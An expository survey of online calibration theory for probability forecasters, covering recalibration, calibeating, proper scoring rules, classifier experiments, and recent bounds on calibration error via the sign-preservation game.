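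The usual way to correct a forecaster is to fit a curve to its past forecasts and outcomes, but this can fail if the future differs from the past. Kuleshov and Ermon (2017), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, avoid this problem by using calibration algorithms that work on every sequence of outcomes. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal parts and run a separate copy of such an algorithm for each part. When the original forecast q falls into a part, only the copy for that part makes the day's forecast and then receives the outcome.

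Suppose dry and rainy days alternate, and the original forecaster gives a 0.2 chance of rain before every dry day and 0.8 before every rainy one. The forecasts separate the two kinds of day perfectly, but each probability is off by 0.2, so R = 0 and K = 0.04. The copy of the calibration algorithm for 0.2 runs only on dry days and soon forecasts the lowest value on its grid, while the copy for 0.8 runs only on rainy days and soon forecasts the highest. A single calibration algorithm that ignored the original forecasts could have ended up with a squared error of 0.25.

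The method preserves accuracy because a calibrated forecaster does at least as well in the long run as any constant forecast. Within one part, the original forecasts are almost constant, so the copy does about as well as they do or better. Combining the copies also preserves calibration. If two copies both forecast 0.4, their days go into the same bin, and the merged bin's error is at most the sum of the two separate errors.

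### Why the loss must be proper

When loss is the absolute difference |p − y|, forecasting the true frequency of rain can be worse than forecasting 0, as shown earlier. Suppose that it rains with chance 1/3 each day, independently of the past. A calibrated forecaster has to say about 1/3 on nearly every day and loses 0.44 a day on average, while an original forecaster who always says 0 loses only 0.33. Any method that makes this original forecaster calibrated therefore adds about 0.11 to its average daily loss.

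Kuleshov and Ermon give these numbers for the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1. A forecaster who noticed that pattern could be calibrated and have no loss, so the argument holds only if the rain is random.

The same thing happens with every loss that is not proper. For such a loss, there is some chance of rain a for which forecasting another value b gives a lower expected loss than forecasting a. If it rains with chance a every day and the original forecaster always forecasts b, the new forecaster must forecast close to a to be calibrated, so its loss is higher. Kuleshov and Ermon conclude that recalibration to arbitrary precision is impossible for these losses. Their method works for bounded proper losses that satisfy a mild continuity condition.

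### How many rounds it takes

The copies make the method converge more slowly, because each one uses only part of the record. With grid spacing δ, both the average calibration error and the added loss are at most of order δ + 1/(δ√T) after T rounds.

Researchers compare methods by the number of rounds needed to reach an average calibration error of ε and an added squared error of ε². The second target is smaller because squared error grows with the square of the change in the forecast. For example, a draw between neighbouring grid values ε apart adds at most ε²/4. Kuleshov and Ermon's bound is the same for both quantities, so δ has to be as small as ε² to meet the second target, and the number of rounds grows like δ^(−4) = ε^(−8).

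Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun (2023), in *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability*, replace the many copies with a single algorithm. They add one number, the loss in excess of the original forecaster's, to the list of calibration errors to which Foster applied Blackwell's theorem. This reduces the bounds to δ + 1/√(δT) for calibration and δ² + 1/√(δT) for the added loss. They estimate that keeping the added loss below 0.1 takes a few hundred rounds with their method and more than ten thousand with the earlier one.

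One setting of their algorithm makes the calibration error and the added loss both shrink like T^(−1/3). Another makes the added loss shrink faster, like T^(−2/5), but the calibration error shrink more slowly, like T^(−1/5).

In July 2026, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, reached ε^(−3) and proved that no method can have a better exponent. Ignoring constant factors, the rates give these numbers of rounds:

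| Method | Rounds | For ε = 0.1 | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov and Ermon | ε^(−8) | 100 million | 10^16 |
| Okoroafor and colleagues | ε^(−4) | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Hu and colleagues | ε^(−3) | 1,000 | 1 million |

Hu and colleagues give the middle figure in their comparison, but the bounds that Okoroafor and colleagues state work out at ε^(−5), which would be 100,000 rounds for ε = 0.1. With the constants in Hu and colleagues' proof included, ε = 0.01 takes roughly 200 million rounds, not one million.

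### Pursuing two goals with one draw

The algorithm of Hu and colleagues must use a single draw both to calibrate the forecasts and to keep their squared error close to the original forecaster's. In each round it gives weight α to calibration and weight β to accuracy, with α + β = 1.

For calibration, the algorithm keeps a number u(s) between −1 and 1 for every grid value s. After a forecast of s, it adds a small multiple of y − s to u(s), so u(s) becomes positive if it has rained more often than forecast on those days and negative if it has rained less often. The algorithm aims to keep u(s)(y − s) small or negative, so that today's error adds little or nothing to past errors in the same direction.

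For accuracy, the forecaster looks at the squared error added by saying s instead of q:

(s − y)² − (q − y)² = 2(q − s)(y − s) − (q − s)².

Both expressions contain the factor y − s. Their weighted sum is therefore

t(s)(y − s) − β(q − s)², where t(s) = α u(s) + 2β(q − s).

Call t(s) the pull at s. It is positive if the forecast should be higher, either because it has rained more often than forecast in that bin or because the original forecaster said something higher. The forecaster can proceed as in Foster and Hart's forecast hedging, with the pull in place of the gap. It looks for two neighbouring grid values where the pull changes from positive to negative and picks one at random, with probabilities that make the average pull zero. If the pull is zero at some grid value, it forecasts that value. It forecasts 0 if the pull at 0 is negative, and 1 if the pull at 1 is positive. The outcome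 then disappears from the expected sum, and what remains is at most α/(2N) + β/(2N²) for a grid spacing of 1/N.

Suppose the grid is in tenths, both weights are 1/2, and the original forecaster says 0.72. Let u be 0.1 at 0.6 and −0.2 at 0.7. The pull is 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17 at 0.6 and −0.1 + 0.02 = −0.08 at 0.7, so the forecaster says 0.6 with probability 0.32 and 0.7 with probability 0.68. The expected results are:

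| Outcome | Calibration: u(s)(y − s) | Added squared error | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −0.028 | +0.034 | 0.003 |
| Dry | +0.076 | −0.070 | 0.003 |

Rain would improve calibration and reduce accuracy, and a dry day would do the opposite. The weighted sum of the two effects is the same small number in both cases.

This calculation is for squared error. Okoroafor and colleagues proved geometrically that a suitable draw exists for every proper loss that changes gradually with the forecast, and Hu and colleagues use their argument.

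A small weighted sum does not guarantee that each goal is met, because success on one could offset a large failure on the other. The algorithm therefore shifts a little weight after each round towards the goal that is doing worse. Steps of size η lead to a shortfall of order η per round on both goals. If a goal starts with no weight, the delay while its weight builds up adds a further shortfall of order 1/(ηT) per round on that goal.

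With η of order ε² and T of order ε^(−3), this extra term is of order ε. That is small enough for calibration, whose target is ε, but too large for accuracy, whose target is ε². The algorithm therefore starts with all the weight on accuracy. This unequal treatment of the two goals is Hu and colleagues' main change to a method they had published a few months earlier, which used the same tolerance for every goal.

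### Why fewer rounds are not enough

For the lower bound, suppose the original forecaster states the true chance of rain each day, and this chance cycles through the values from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of ε.

The new forecaster could repeat these forecasts. That adds no squared error, and the only calibration error comes from chance. There are about 1/(2ε) bins, so each receives about 2εT days, and the frequency of rain in a bin typically differs from the forecast by an amount of order 1/√(εT). This difference falls to ε only when T reaches the order of ε^(−3). For ε = 0.01, there are 51 bins. After 10,000 days, each has about 196 days, and the typical difference is nearly 0.03. After a million days, it is under 0.003.

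A forecaster might try to reduce the noise by merging bins, or by deliberately shifting some forecasts to cancel a bin's surplus of rainy days. Either method means forecasting p when the true chance is q, which adds exactly (p − q)² to the expected squared error. If this addition must average at most ε², a typical shift is no larger than about ε, one step on the grid. The forecaster can therefore merge only a few neighbouring bins, and the noise stays at the same order of magnitude.

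A forecaster who cares only about calibration does not face this restriction and can manage with slightly fewer rounds, so the lower bound shows that keeping another forecaster's accuracy takes extra rounds. Hu and colleagues got the argument from large language models after giving them a related lower bound as a starting point.

### Calibeating: matching the refinement score

Recalibration only requires the new forecasts to be about as accurate as the original ones. But if the original forecaster is miscalibrated, putting the correct labels on the same bins would reduce its squared error from B to R. Foster and Hart call it calibeating when a forecaster achieves this reduction without knowing the correct labels in advance.

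Their rule, published in 2023, is deterministic. Each day's new forecast is the proportion of rainy days among all earlier days with the same original forecast. If it has rained on 4 of the 10 earlier days with an original forecast of 0.7, the next 0.7 is replaced with 0.4. The first time an original forecast appears, any number can replace it.

The rule uses only the sorting of the original forecasts into bins, not their values. Foster and Hart point out that it would work just as well if the original forecaster said "a red day" or "a nice day" instead of giving a number. A forecaster can also apply the rule to its own predictions by working out the forecast it would have made and publishing the past frequency in that forecast's bin instead.

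To find the cost of the rule, consider a single bin. Let m be the proportion of rainy days among the first n − 1 days, and let d = y − m be the error of the rule on day n. The new outcome moves the mean by d/n. The sum of squared distances from the mean therefore increases by

d² − n(d/n)² = (1 − 1/n)d².

Over the whole game, these increases add up to the total squared error of the best fixed label. On day n, the increase is (1 − 1/n)d² and the rule's squared error is d², so the rule's excess is d²/n, which is at most 1/n. Its total excess after n days is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is at most ln n + 1.

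With b bins, the total excess is largest when the days are spread evenly, and dividing by T gives

B of the rule ≤ R of the original forecaster + (b/T) × (ln(T/b) + 1).

For 11 bins and a million rounds, the last term is 0.00014, much less than the 0.0025 that a random draw between neighbouring tenths can add.

No method can do substantially better. Foster and Hart consider an original forecaster with a single bin and let it rain each day with a fixed chance, drawn at random beforehand. Every method then has a total excess of at least about (ln T)/4 on average, because it takes time to learn the chance. The simple rule can reach this level if the forecaster adds one imaginary day with half a day's rain to the bin, which divides the bound on the excess by four. After three rainy days out of three, the forecaster would then forecast 3.5/4 = 0.875 instead of 1.

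The number of bins has to grow more slowly than the number of days. If the original forecaster never repeats a forecast, every bin contains a single day and R is 0, even when the outcomes are unpredictable coin tosses.

### A forecaster whom Nature always contradicts

Dawid's rule makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Against this rule, every deterministic forecaster has a squared error of at least 0.25 but R = 0, so calibeating should reduce the squared error to almost zero.

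In the earlier example, the forecaster stated the proportion of rainy days so far, rounded to a tenth. Suppose a second forecaster applies the calibeating rule to these forecasts and says 0.5 the first time each bin comes up.

| Round | Original forecast | Calibeating forecast | Outcome | Squared error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 (new bin) | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 (new bin) | 1 | 0.25 |
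| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 (new bin) | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 (new bin) | 1 | 0.25 |

The second forecaster is wrong only when a bin is new. A grid of tenths has 11 bins, so its squared errors add up to at most 2.75, however long the game lasts. The original forecaster reaches that total within 11 rounds.

This is consistent with the theorem that Nature can defeat any deterministic forecaster, because here Nature is contradicting the original forecaster, which benefits the second. If Nature contradicted the second forecaster instead, that forecaster's squared error would be at least 0.25. The calibeating guarantee would still hold, because the original forecaster's bins would then contain nearly equal numbers of ones and zeros, and R would be close to its maximum of 0.25.

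### Calibeating with calibrated forecasts

The calibeating rule is deterministic, so it cannot be calibrated for every sequence of outcomes. A third forecaster could then calibeat the second, a fourth could calibeat the third, and so on, with small errors accumulating at each step. Foster and Hart avoid this regress with a randomised version that is itself calibrated.

They sort the days into joint bins by the original forecast and the new one. For example, one bin contains the days on which the original forecast was 0.3 and the new one was 0.4. The new forecaster runs a separate forecast-hedging procedure for each value of the original forecast, much as Kuleshov and Ermon do. This makes the frequency of rain in every joint bin close to the new forecast, which is 0.4 in the example.

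The new forecaster is calibrated because each of its bins is a union of joint bins, and in each joint bin the observed frequency is close to the forecast. It also calibeats the original forecaster. Because it is calibrated on the joint bins, its squared error is about equal to their refinement score, and splitting bins never raises a refinement score. Its squared error is therefore at most the original forecaster's refinement score, R, plus a small error.

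If the original forecaster uses b values and the new one has a grid of g values that comes within δ of every probability, this error is at most δ² + bg(ln T + 1)/T in expectation. The same bound applies to K. If both forecasters use the 11 probabilities 0, 0.1, ..., 1, there are 121 joint bins, and after a million rounds the bound is 0.0025 + 0.0018 = 0.0043.

The method is slow because it has many joint bins. To get both an average calibration error of ε and a squared error within ε² of R, the forecaster needs a grid of about 1/ε values. If the original forecaster also uses about 1/ε values, there are about ε^(−2) joint bins, and the method takes on the order of ε^(−4) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Achieving either goal alone takes only about ε^(−3) rounds.

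Chen, Huang, Jordan and Luo (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, also reach ε^(−4) for both goals together, with a method that can handle several original forecasters at once. Hu and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues end their paper by asking whether a forecaster can achieve the best rate for each goal separately while meeting both at the same time, and whether this is possible for losses other than squared error.

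Hu and colleagues answer yes to both by carrying out two steps in each round:

1. Apply the simple calibeating rule to the original forecast. The result has a squared error within ε²/2 of R but may be miscalibrated.
2. Recalibrate that result with the two-goal algorithm. This makes the forecasts calibrated and adds at most another ε²/2.

Joint bins are no longer necessary. If the original forecaster uses b values, the number of rounds needed is of order ε^(−3) + b log(b/ε)/ε², which is ε^(−3) up to a logarithm when b is about 1/ε. This result also holds under the stricter requirement that √K, rather than the average error, be at most ε, but for this Hu and colleagues use a different algorithm that needs more rounds by a logarithmic factor.

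The match with the best separate rates holds when the original forecaster uses about 1/ε values. If it uses only a few, the simple rule alone comes within less than ε² of R. With 11 values and a billion rounds, the rule exceeds R by at most about 0.0000002, while ε² is about 0.000001 when ε = T^(−1/3).

A forecaster may also want to calibeat several others at once. Foster and Hart's basic solution sorts the days by the combination of the others' forecasts. If those forecasts are in tenths, this gives 121 bins for two forecasters and 161,051 for five. Following an idea of Chen and colleagues, Hu and colleagues apply the simple rule to each forecaster separately, then take a weighted average of the results, with more weight on forecasters with smaller past losses. For m forecasters, this adds only about log(m)/ε² rounds.

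### Tests on image classifiers

Hu and colleagues tried the methods on neural networks that classify photographs. One network had learned to tell cats from dogs and was right on 89.6% of the test images. They showed it the 2,000 test images 100 times in varying order, which gave 200,000 rounds. From the halfway point on, they swapped each correct label with a chance of 20%, so that the network became overconfident. The average calibration errors over the whole run were:

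| Forecasts | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.154 |
| Calibeating rule | 0.058 |
| Recalibration | 0.012 |
| Calibeating, then recalibration | 0.013 |

Recalibration thus removed more than 90% of the error. The calibeating rule removed less than two thirds, which fits the theory, because the rule guarantees only a small squared error. The rule also needs time to adapt to the swapped labels because it weights all past days equally.

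The second network sorted images into 100 classes. The forecast was the probability the network gave to the class it rated most probable, and the outcome was whether that class was correct. After each correction, Hu and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the other classes, which could make a different class the most probable. The run had a million rounds.

| Forecasts | Average calibration error | Squared error | Correct class |
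|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.233 | 0.559 | 65.5% |
| Calibeating rule | 0.085 | 0.515 | 62.1% |
| Recalibration | 0.031 | 0.553 | 64.4% |
| Calibeating, then recalibration | 0.066 | 0.512 | 63.5% |

These squared errors must be on a different scale from B, because B could not exceed about 0.30 for a yes-or-no forecast with the network's hit rate and calibration score. Only comparisons between rows are therefore informative. The combination had the lowest squared error, just below that of the calibeating rule alone. Recalibration alone gave the best calibration, with less than half the calibration error of the combination. The theory does not cover this experiment, because a correction can change which class is evaluated at the next step. All three methods slightly reduced how often the network chose the correct class.

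### Other scoring rules

Foster and Vohra's theorem and the first calibeating results concern squared error, but a user may care about a different proper loss. In *Proper Calibeating*, updated in June 2026, Foster and Hart show that calibration extends to all bounded proper losses, but calibeating does not.

For calibration, consider a bin with forecast p and frequency f. Its calibration score under another loss is the average loss that the forecaster would have saved by saying f instead of p. Let g(x) be the loss of forecast x if it rains minus its loss if it is dry. A short calculation shows that

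(expected reduction in loss from forecasting f instead of p when the chance is f) + (expected reduction in loss from forecasting p instead of f when the chance is p) = (f − p)(g(p) − g(f)).

Because the loss is proper, neither saving is negative, so each is at most the right-hand side. If the loss is bounded, the saving is therefore at most a fixed multiple of |f − p|, and its average over the bins is at most a multiple of √K. If the loss also changes gradually, g(p) − g(f) is itself at most a multiple of |f − p|, and the bound improves to a multiple of K. If K goes to zero, so does the calibration score under all these losses, without any change to the algorithm. The logarithmic loss is an exception because it is unbounded.

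Calibeating compares two refinement scores, and a different loss can rank them differently. In Foster and Hart's counterexample, it rains on five of ten days, and two calibrated forecasters sort the days in different ways:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Squared error | Spherical loss | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 on five days, 0.8 on five days | 0.16 | −0.8246 | 2 of 10 |
| Second | 0.5 on six days, 0 on two days, 1 on two days | 0.15 | −0.8243 | 3 of 10 |

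The second forecaster calibeats the first in squared error, but the first is slightly better under the spherical loss introduced earlier. Repeating the ten days for ever preserves the difference.

The last column shows a larger reversal. A listener who guesses each day whether it will rain, always picking the more likely outcome, makes one mistake in each of the first forecaster's bins. With the second forecaster, the listener is right on the four days with a forecast of 0 or 1 but wrong on three of the other six.

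Both forecasters are calibrated, so a forecaster can be calibrated and calibeat another in squared error, yet still lose information that the other had. The joint bins show this loss. It never rains on the days when the first forecaster says 0.2 and the second says 0.5, although it rains on half of all the days when the second says 0.5.

Foster and Hart fix this by requiring calibration on every joint bin, which their randomised procedure already provides. Calibration on the joint bins carries over to other losses, and splitting bins lowers the refinement score under every proper loss, so the procedure calibeats the original forecaster under all bounded proper losses at once. The error bound is now the square root of the earlier bound times a constant that depends on the loss, so 0.0043 in squared error would become about 0.066 times that constant.

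The running-average rule also works for every proper loss that changes gradually, with an excess of the same order as before, b × log T/T, but it can fail when the loss has a jump. If the original forecaster always gives the same forecast, the rule's forecast is the proportion of rainy days so far. When the weather alternates, as in the earlier example, that proportion can keep falling on the wrong side of 0.5. In Foster and Hart's version, which starts with a dry day, a listener who expects rain whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 is wrong every day, while any fixed forecast would make the listener wrong only half the time.

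Hu and colleagues' faster method covers proper losses that change gradually, but the user must choose the loss beforehand because the algorithm uses it to calculate each draw. Foster and Hart's joint bins need more rounds, but their guarantee holds for listeners whose losses the forecaster doesn't know.

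## How fast calibration error can be made to shrink

A forecaster who cares only about calibration can manage with slightly fewer rounds than recalibration requires, but nobody knows how few.

How fast calibration error can shrink depends on whether it has to reach a fixed tolerance or go to zero. A weather service that accepts an average error of 0.05 can keep using a grid of tenths, and only needs to know how quickly the error falls to 0.05. A service that wants the error to vanish has to keep refining its grid. Researchers know the rate for a fixed tolerance, but for an error that goes to zero they know only that the best possible exponent of T in the cumulative calibration error lies between 0.54389 and 0.662942288.

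### A fixed tolerance

Foster's algorithm with m intervals has an expected average error of at most 1/(2m) + √(m/T) after T days. The first term is the tolerance ε, half the width of an interval. The second shrinks like 1/√T, a rate that several other algorithms also achieve. With ten intervals, ε is 0.05, and the bound exceeds it by 0.0032 after a million days and by 0.00032 after 100 million.

Gupta and Ramdas proved that no forecaster can guarantee a rate faster than 1/√T. They use a theorem about Blackwell's games that Mannor and Perchet published in 2013, which applies under two conditions. First, the tolerance must be the smallest the grid allows, which it is because the chance of rain may lie halfway between two forecasts. Second, the forecaster must sometimes need a random draw to stay within the tolerance. This is true because after some records only an even mixture of two neighbouring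 forecasts works, and Nature could exploit either forecast on its own. Roughly speaking, random fluctuations in the draws then add up to order √T over T rounds, or 1/√T per round.

This bound probably can't be proved using fair coin tosses, because calibration is too easy on them. Gupta and Ramdas constructed a forecaster whose expected calibration error on coin tosses exceeds the tolerance by at most about 1/T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

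Their result does not show what happens when the error must shrink to zero, because they keep the grid fixed and their constant may depend on it. Lower bounds for an error that shrinks to zero do not imply their result either, because an average error of T^(−0.472), for example, eventually drops below any fixed tolerance.

### Two ways to beat an honest forecaster

Coin tosses do limit how fast the error can shrink to zero. Qiao and Valiant (2020) state in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* that the best reply to fair coin tosses is to forecast 0.5 every day. The cumulative error over T days is then the difference between the number of rainy days and T/2, which averages about 0.4 × √T, or 400 for a million days.

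Hart's upper bound on calibration error is T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million days. No smaller exponent is possible for honest forecasters, meaning those who always state the true chance of rain or something very close to it. Suppose Nature divides a million days into 100 epochs of 10,000 days, with a 1% chance of rain in the first epoch, 2% in the second and so on up to 100%. An honest forecaster fills 100 bins, and the chance errors in these bins add up to about 3,100.

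But a forecaster who says 0.505 every day does much better here, with an expected error of only about 330. All the days go into one bin, so the wet epochs offset the dry ones.

A forecaster can also cover up old errors. Suppose Nature tosses a fair coin to decide the weather for the first third of the days, makes it rain every day for the next third, and then keeps it dry. The forecaster says 0.5 during the coin tosses, and it rains on, say, 200 fewer days than those forecasts imply. Rain is then certain, but the forecaster keeps saying 0.5 for another 400 days, each of which reduces the shortfall by half a day. After that the forecaster says 1 until the rain stops and 0 from then on, and finishes with no calibration error.

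Qiao and Valiant found a countermeasure to each trick. Nature can counter the single big bin by stopping early. A forecaster who says 0.505 from the start has a huge error after the first 25 dry epochs, and Nature can keep that error from shrinking by keeping the weather dry until the end. In general, whenever the error reaches some level B, either the bins with too much rain or the bins with too little account for at least half of it. If the bins with too much rain do, Nature makes it rain every day from then on, which can't reduce their surplus. The final error is therefore at least B/2, so Nature only has to force a large error at some point in the game.

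Nature can counter covering up by changing the chance of rain. If the coin tosses left too much rain in the bin for 0.5, Nature moves to a higher chance, such as 0.75, so that forecasting 0.5 again would only increase the surplus. If they left too little, it moves to 0.25. But each move halves the range of chances Nature can still use, so after about log₂ T moves the remaining chances are practically equal.

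### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant reduced the question of how many errors Nature can protect to a board game on a row of k empty cells. The players are the pointer, who stands for Nature, and the labeller, who stands for the forecaster. In each round the pointer chooses an empty cell and the labeller writes a plus or a minus in it. The new sign erases every plus to its right and every minus to its left. The pointer wants many signs to survive, and the labeller wants few.

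Each cell represents a chance of rain, rising from left to right, and each round represents many days with the chosen cell's chance. A plus means it rained more than the forecasts implied, and a minus means it rained less. The forecaster can repair a surplus of rain only on days with a lower chance, so a plus can be lost when Nature chooses a cell to its left.

Here is a game on seven cells in which the pointer always chooses the middle of the cells that are still safe:

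| Round | Cell | Sign | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | + | · · · + · · · |
| 2 | 6 | − | · · · + · − · |
| 3 | 5 | + | · · · + + − · |

To keep the plus in cell 4 and the minus in cell 6, the pointer must then choose a cell between them. It chooses cell 5, so all three signs survive. If the labeller had replied differently, the pointer would have chosen other cells and still kept three signs. A fourth round would not increase the number of surviving signs, because choosing cell 7 erases the minus, and choosing cell 1, 2 or 3 erases both pluses.

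A pointer that chooses the cells from left to right does far worse, because the labeller writes a minus every time and each new minus erases the previous one.

The halving strategy protects t signs with 2^t − 1 cells, so 255 cells are enough for eight signs. The number of protected signs therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of cells, which is too slow to improve the exponent of T. Qiao and Valiant get faster growth by nesting the game in itself. They divide 65,025 cells into 255 blocks of 255, and the pointer chooses blocks by the halving strategy. The pointer plays a complete eight-round game in each chosen block, and the more common sign among the survivors becomes the block's sign. The pointer then chooses later blocks on the side where signs of that kind are safe. Each of the first seven blocks keeps at least four of its eight signs and the last keeps all eight, so at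 least 36 of the 64 signs survive. Each further level of nesting multiplies the number of cells by 255, the number of rounds by 8 and the number of survivors by at least 4.5.

### From surviving signs to a lower bound

Suppose that in a game with k cells and k^α rounds, the pointer can protect about k^β signs. Nature then plays k^α epochs of T/k^α days each, and the forecaster has two options in every epoch.

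- The forecaster can spend many of the days on forecasts that differ from the true chance by 1/k or more. These differences add up to an error of order T/k^(α+1), and Nature stops early to preserve it.
- The forecaster can stay close to the true chance. The epoch then leaves a chance error of order √(T/k^α), and if its sign survives, the forecaster cannot repair much of it later. The k^β survivors together contribute k^β × √(T/k^α).

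Nature chooses k so that both amounts are equal. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error is then of order T^c with

c = (2β + 1)/(α + 2β + 2).

The nested game has α ≈ 0.375 and β ≈ 0.271, which gives c ≈ 0.5287. This was the first lower bound above √T.

An exponent like this describes very long games. With the constants in Qiao and Valiant's proof, the guaranteed error for a million days is less than 1, so at that length the coin tosses still give a much better bound. The method also can't give an exponent above 3/5, which it would reach if the pointer could protect a fixed share of k signs in k rounds, making α and β both 1.

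### A board with reusable cells

Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, changed two rules. The pointer may return to a cell whose sign has gone, and the labeller may choose which of the endangered signs to remove. With these changes, results about the game translate into results about calibration in both directions:

- If the pointer can protect n^β signs in n^α rounds on n cells, every forecaster has an error of order at least T^((β+1)/(α+2)) against some Nature, apart from logarithmic factors.
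- If the labeller can keep the number of survivors after n rounds on n cells down to the order of n^(1−ε), there is a forecaster with an error of order at most T^(2/3−ε/18).

The lower-bound formula is more favourable to Nature than Qiao and Valiant's, partly because Nature now also tracks the errors that dishonest forecasts leave in other parts of the board. For the nested game, it gives an exponent of 0.535 instead of 0.5287. With α = β = 1 it gives 2/3, so Foster and Vohra's exponent would be the best possible if the pointer could protect a fixed share of n signs in n rounds.

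Dagan and colleagues proved that the pointer cannot do this, because for some ε above zero the labeller can hold the survivors to the order of n^(1−ε). Their result gave the first improvement on the T^(2/3) upper bound since 1998. They also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389 by finding a better strategy for the pointer. In that proof Nature draws the whole sequence of outcomes at random before the game, so the outcomes don't depend on the forecasts. Qiao and Valiant had conjectured that such randomness would be enough, though in their own proof Nature reacts to the forecasts.

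### How the signs keep account of bias

To turn a labeller into a forecaster, Dagan and colleagues begin like Hart, with a forecaster who knows Nature's conditional probability of rain, here called e. The gap between outcome and forecast again splits into two parts, bias and chance:

y − p = (e − p) + (y − e).

If the forecaster uses L different forecasts over the whole game, chance contributes at most √(LT) to the expected cumulative error. Using fewer different forecasts reduces this amount but increases an honest forecaster's bias. To get the error below T^(2/3), the forecaster has to use a coarse grid and make the biases cancel.

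The signs on the board show which biases the forecaster can still cancel. In the version Dai and Fishelson use, each cell is an interval of probabilities. A plus means the forecaster states the lower end of the interval, which creates a positive bias, and a minus means the forecaster states the upper end.

Suppose the cell from 0.4 to 0.5 contains a plus, and e is 0.47 for 100 days. The forecaster says 0.4 each day, which adds 0.07 a day to the bias stored in that cell, for a total of 7. If Nature then lowers e to 0.32, the forecaster keeps saying 0.4. Each day now removes 0.08, and after 75 days the stored bias is down to 1. The forecaster stops reducing it there, because only a bias below 1 can change sign in a single day. An honest forecaster with a grid of tenths would have said 0.5 and then 0.3, filling two bins instead of one.

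If Nature had raised e to 0.55 instead, forecasting 0.4 would have increased the bias. The plus sign would have remained, and the forecaster would have needed a new sign in the cell from 0.5 to 0.6.

Each day, the forecaster first looks for a stored bias that today's e can reduce. If there is none, the forecaster adds a little bias to the cell that contains e, in the direction of the cell's sign. If the cell is empty, the forecaster first asks the labeller for a sign. Each cell can store only a limited amount of bias, and once it is full, the forecaster turns to another board, which may have narrower cells that add less bias per day. At the end, the stored bias on a board is at most the cell limit times the number of surviving signs, plus a small allowance for each cell used, so the total bias stays small if the labeller leaves few surviving signs.

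### Why the labeller can save a little each time

The labeller's strategy recursively divides the board into halves, treating each half as a smaller game, until it reaches single cells. The aim is to show that at most about n^α × t^β signs survive after t rounds on n cells, with α + β below 1.

If this holds for each half and the rounds divide evenly between them, the survivors from both halves number at most

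2 × (n/2)^α × (t/2)^β = 2^(1−α−β) × n^α × t^β.

This is slightly too many. For α + β = 0.99 the extra factor is 1.007, so the labeller has to save only 0.7% at every halving. The source of this saving depends on how the pointer plays.

If the pointer uses one half much more than the other, the bound is already smaller, because t^β grows more slowly than t. If the pointer keeps switching between the halves, each move on the right removes the minuses on the left, and each move on the left removes the pluses on the right.

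The hard case is a pointer that leaves the left half and stays on the right from then on. The minuses on the left disappear, but the pluses there remain permanently. The labeller responds by favouring minuses on the right. This adds fewer new pluses, which makes up for the old ones it can no longer remove, and the extra minuses do little harm because the left half has none. Since the labeller cannot know whether the pointer has left for good, it guesses the length of play and starts again with a larger guess if the first is wrong.

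### An algorithm and an explicit exponent

Dagan and colleagues left two gaps. Like Hart's minimax proof, theirs provides no practical algorithm, and they gave no value for ε.

Zihan Zhang filled the first gap in July 2026 with *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*. Each day, Zhang's forecaster computes a substitute for e and feeds it into Dagan and colleagues' procedure. Their theorem already bounds the part of the error that comes from the difference between forecast and substitute. The rest comes from the difference between substitute and outcome, which a Blackwell-style correction controls by a sum-of-squares argument like the one for Foster's algorithm. This works because the procedure uses few different forecasts. The error bound is the same as before, apart from a factor of log T.

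The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is far from practical. It takes on the order of T^(7/2) × log T steps, which for a million days is about 2 × 10^22 if the constant factor is 1. A computer that performs ten billion steps per second would need more than 60,000 years.

In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson supplied the missing value of ε. They simplified the labeller's strategy from four phases to two, so they could search for good values of α and β by computer and then verify them by proof. They chose α ≈ 0.00825 and β ≈ 0.95746, so ε = 1 − α − β is about 0.034. On a board with a million cells, this allows about 620,000 survivors after a million rounds, ignoring constants.

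They also improved the conversion from the game to calibration, which gives an exponent of (2 + ε)/(3 + 2ε), or 0.662942288. With the earlier conversion, the same labeller would give 0.66476, so about half of the improvement on 2/3 comes from this step.

The table compares the powers of T, again ignoring constants:

| Source | Type of bound | Exponent | Cumulative error, million days | Days until average error is 1% |
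|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra | upper | 2/3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dai and Fishelson | upper | 0.662942288 | 9,500 | 860,000 |
| Dagan and colleagues | lower | 0.54389 | 1,830 | 24,000 |
| Qiao and Valiant | lower | 0.528 | 1,470 | 17,000 |
| Fair coin tosses | lower | 1/2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The improvement in the upper bound is tiny in practice, since Dai and Fishelson's power of T is half as large as T^(2/3) only after about 10^81 days. It matters for theory because it shows that 2/3, which had looked like a natural limit, is not one. The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds is much larger. If some forecaster could match the lower bound, its error after a million days would be less than a fifth of the upper bound.

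In November 2026, Ji and Gu still listed Dagan and colleagues' lower bound of T^0.54389 as the best one. For smooth calibration, which counts nearby forecasts together, they closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds at √T.

### What happens when dishonesty counts

The improvement on T^(2/3) comes entirely from forecasts that deliberately differ from the true chance of rain. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that this improvement disappears under multicalibration, a stricter test that requires the forecasts to be calibrated within each of several groups of days. The groups may depend on the forecast itself.

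In the proof, the forecaster learns the true chance of rain each morning. As in the lower bound for recalibration, this chance cycles through evenly spaced values between 0.25 and 0.75, here about T^(1/3) of them. The days fall into three groups: those when the forecast is clearly above the true chance, clearly below it, or about right.

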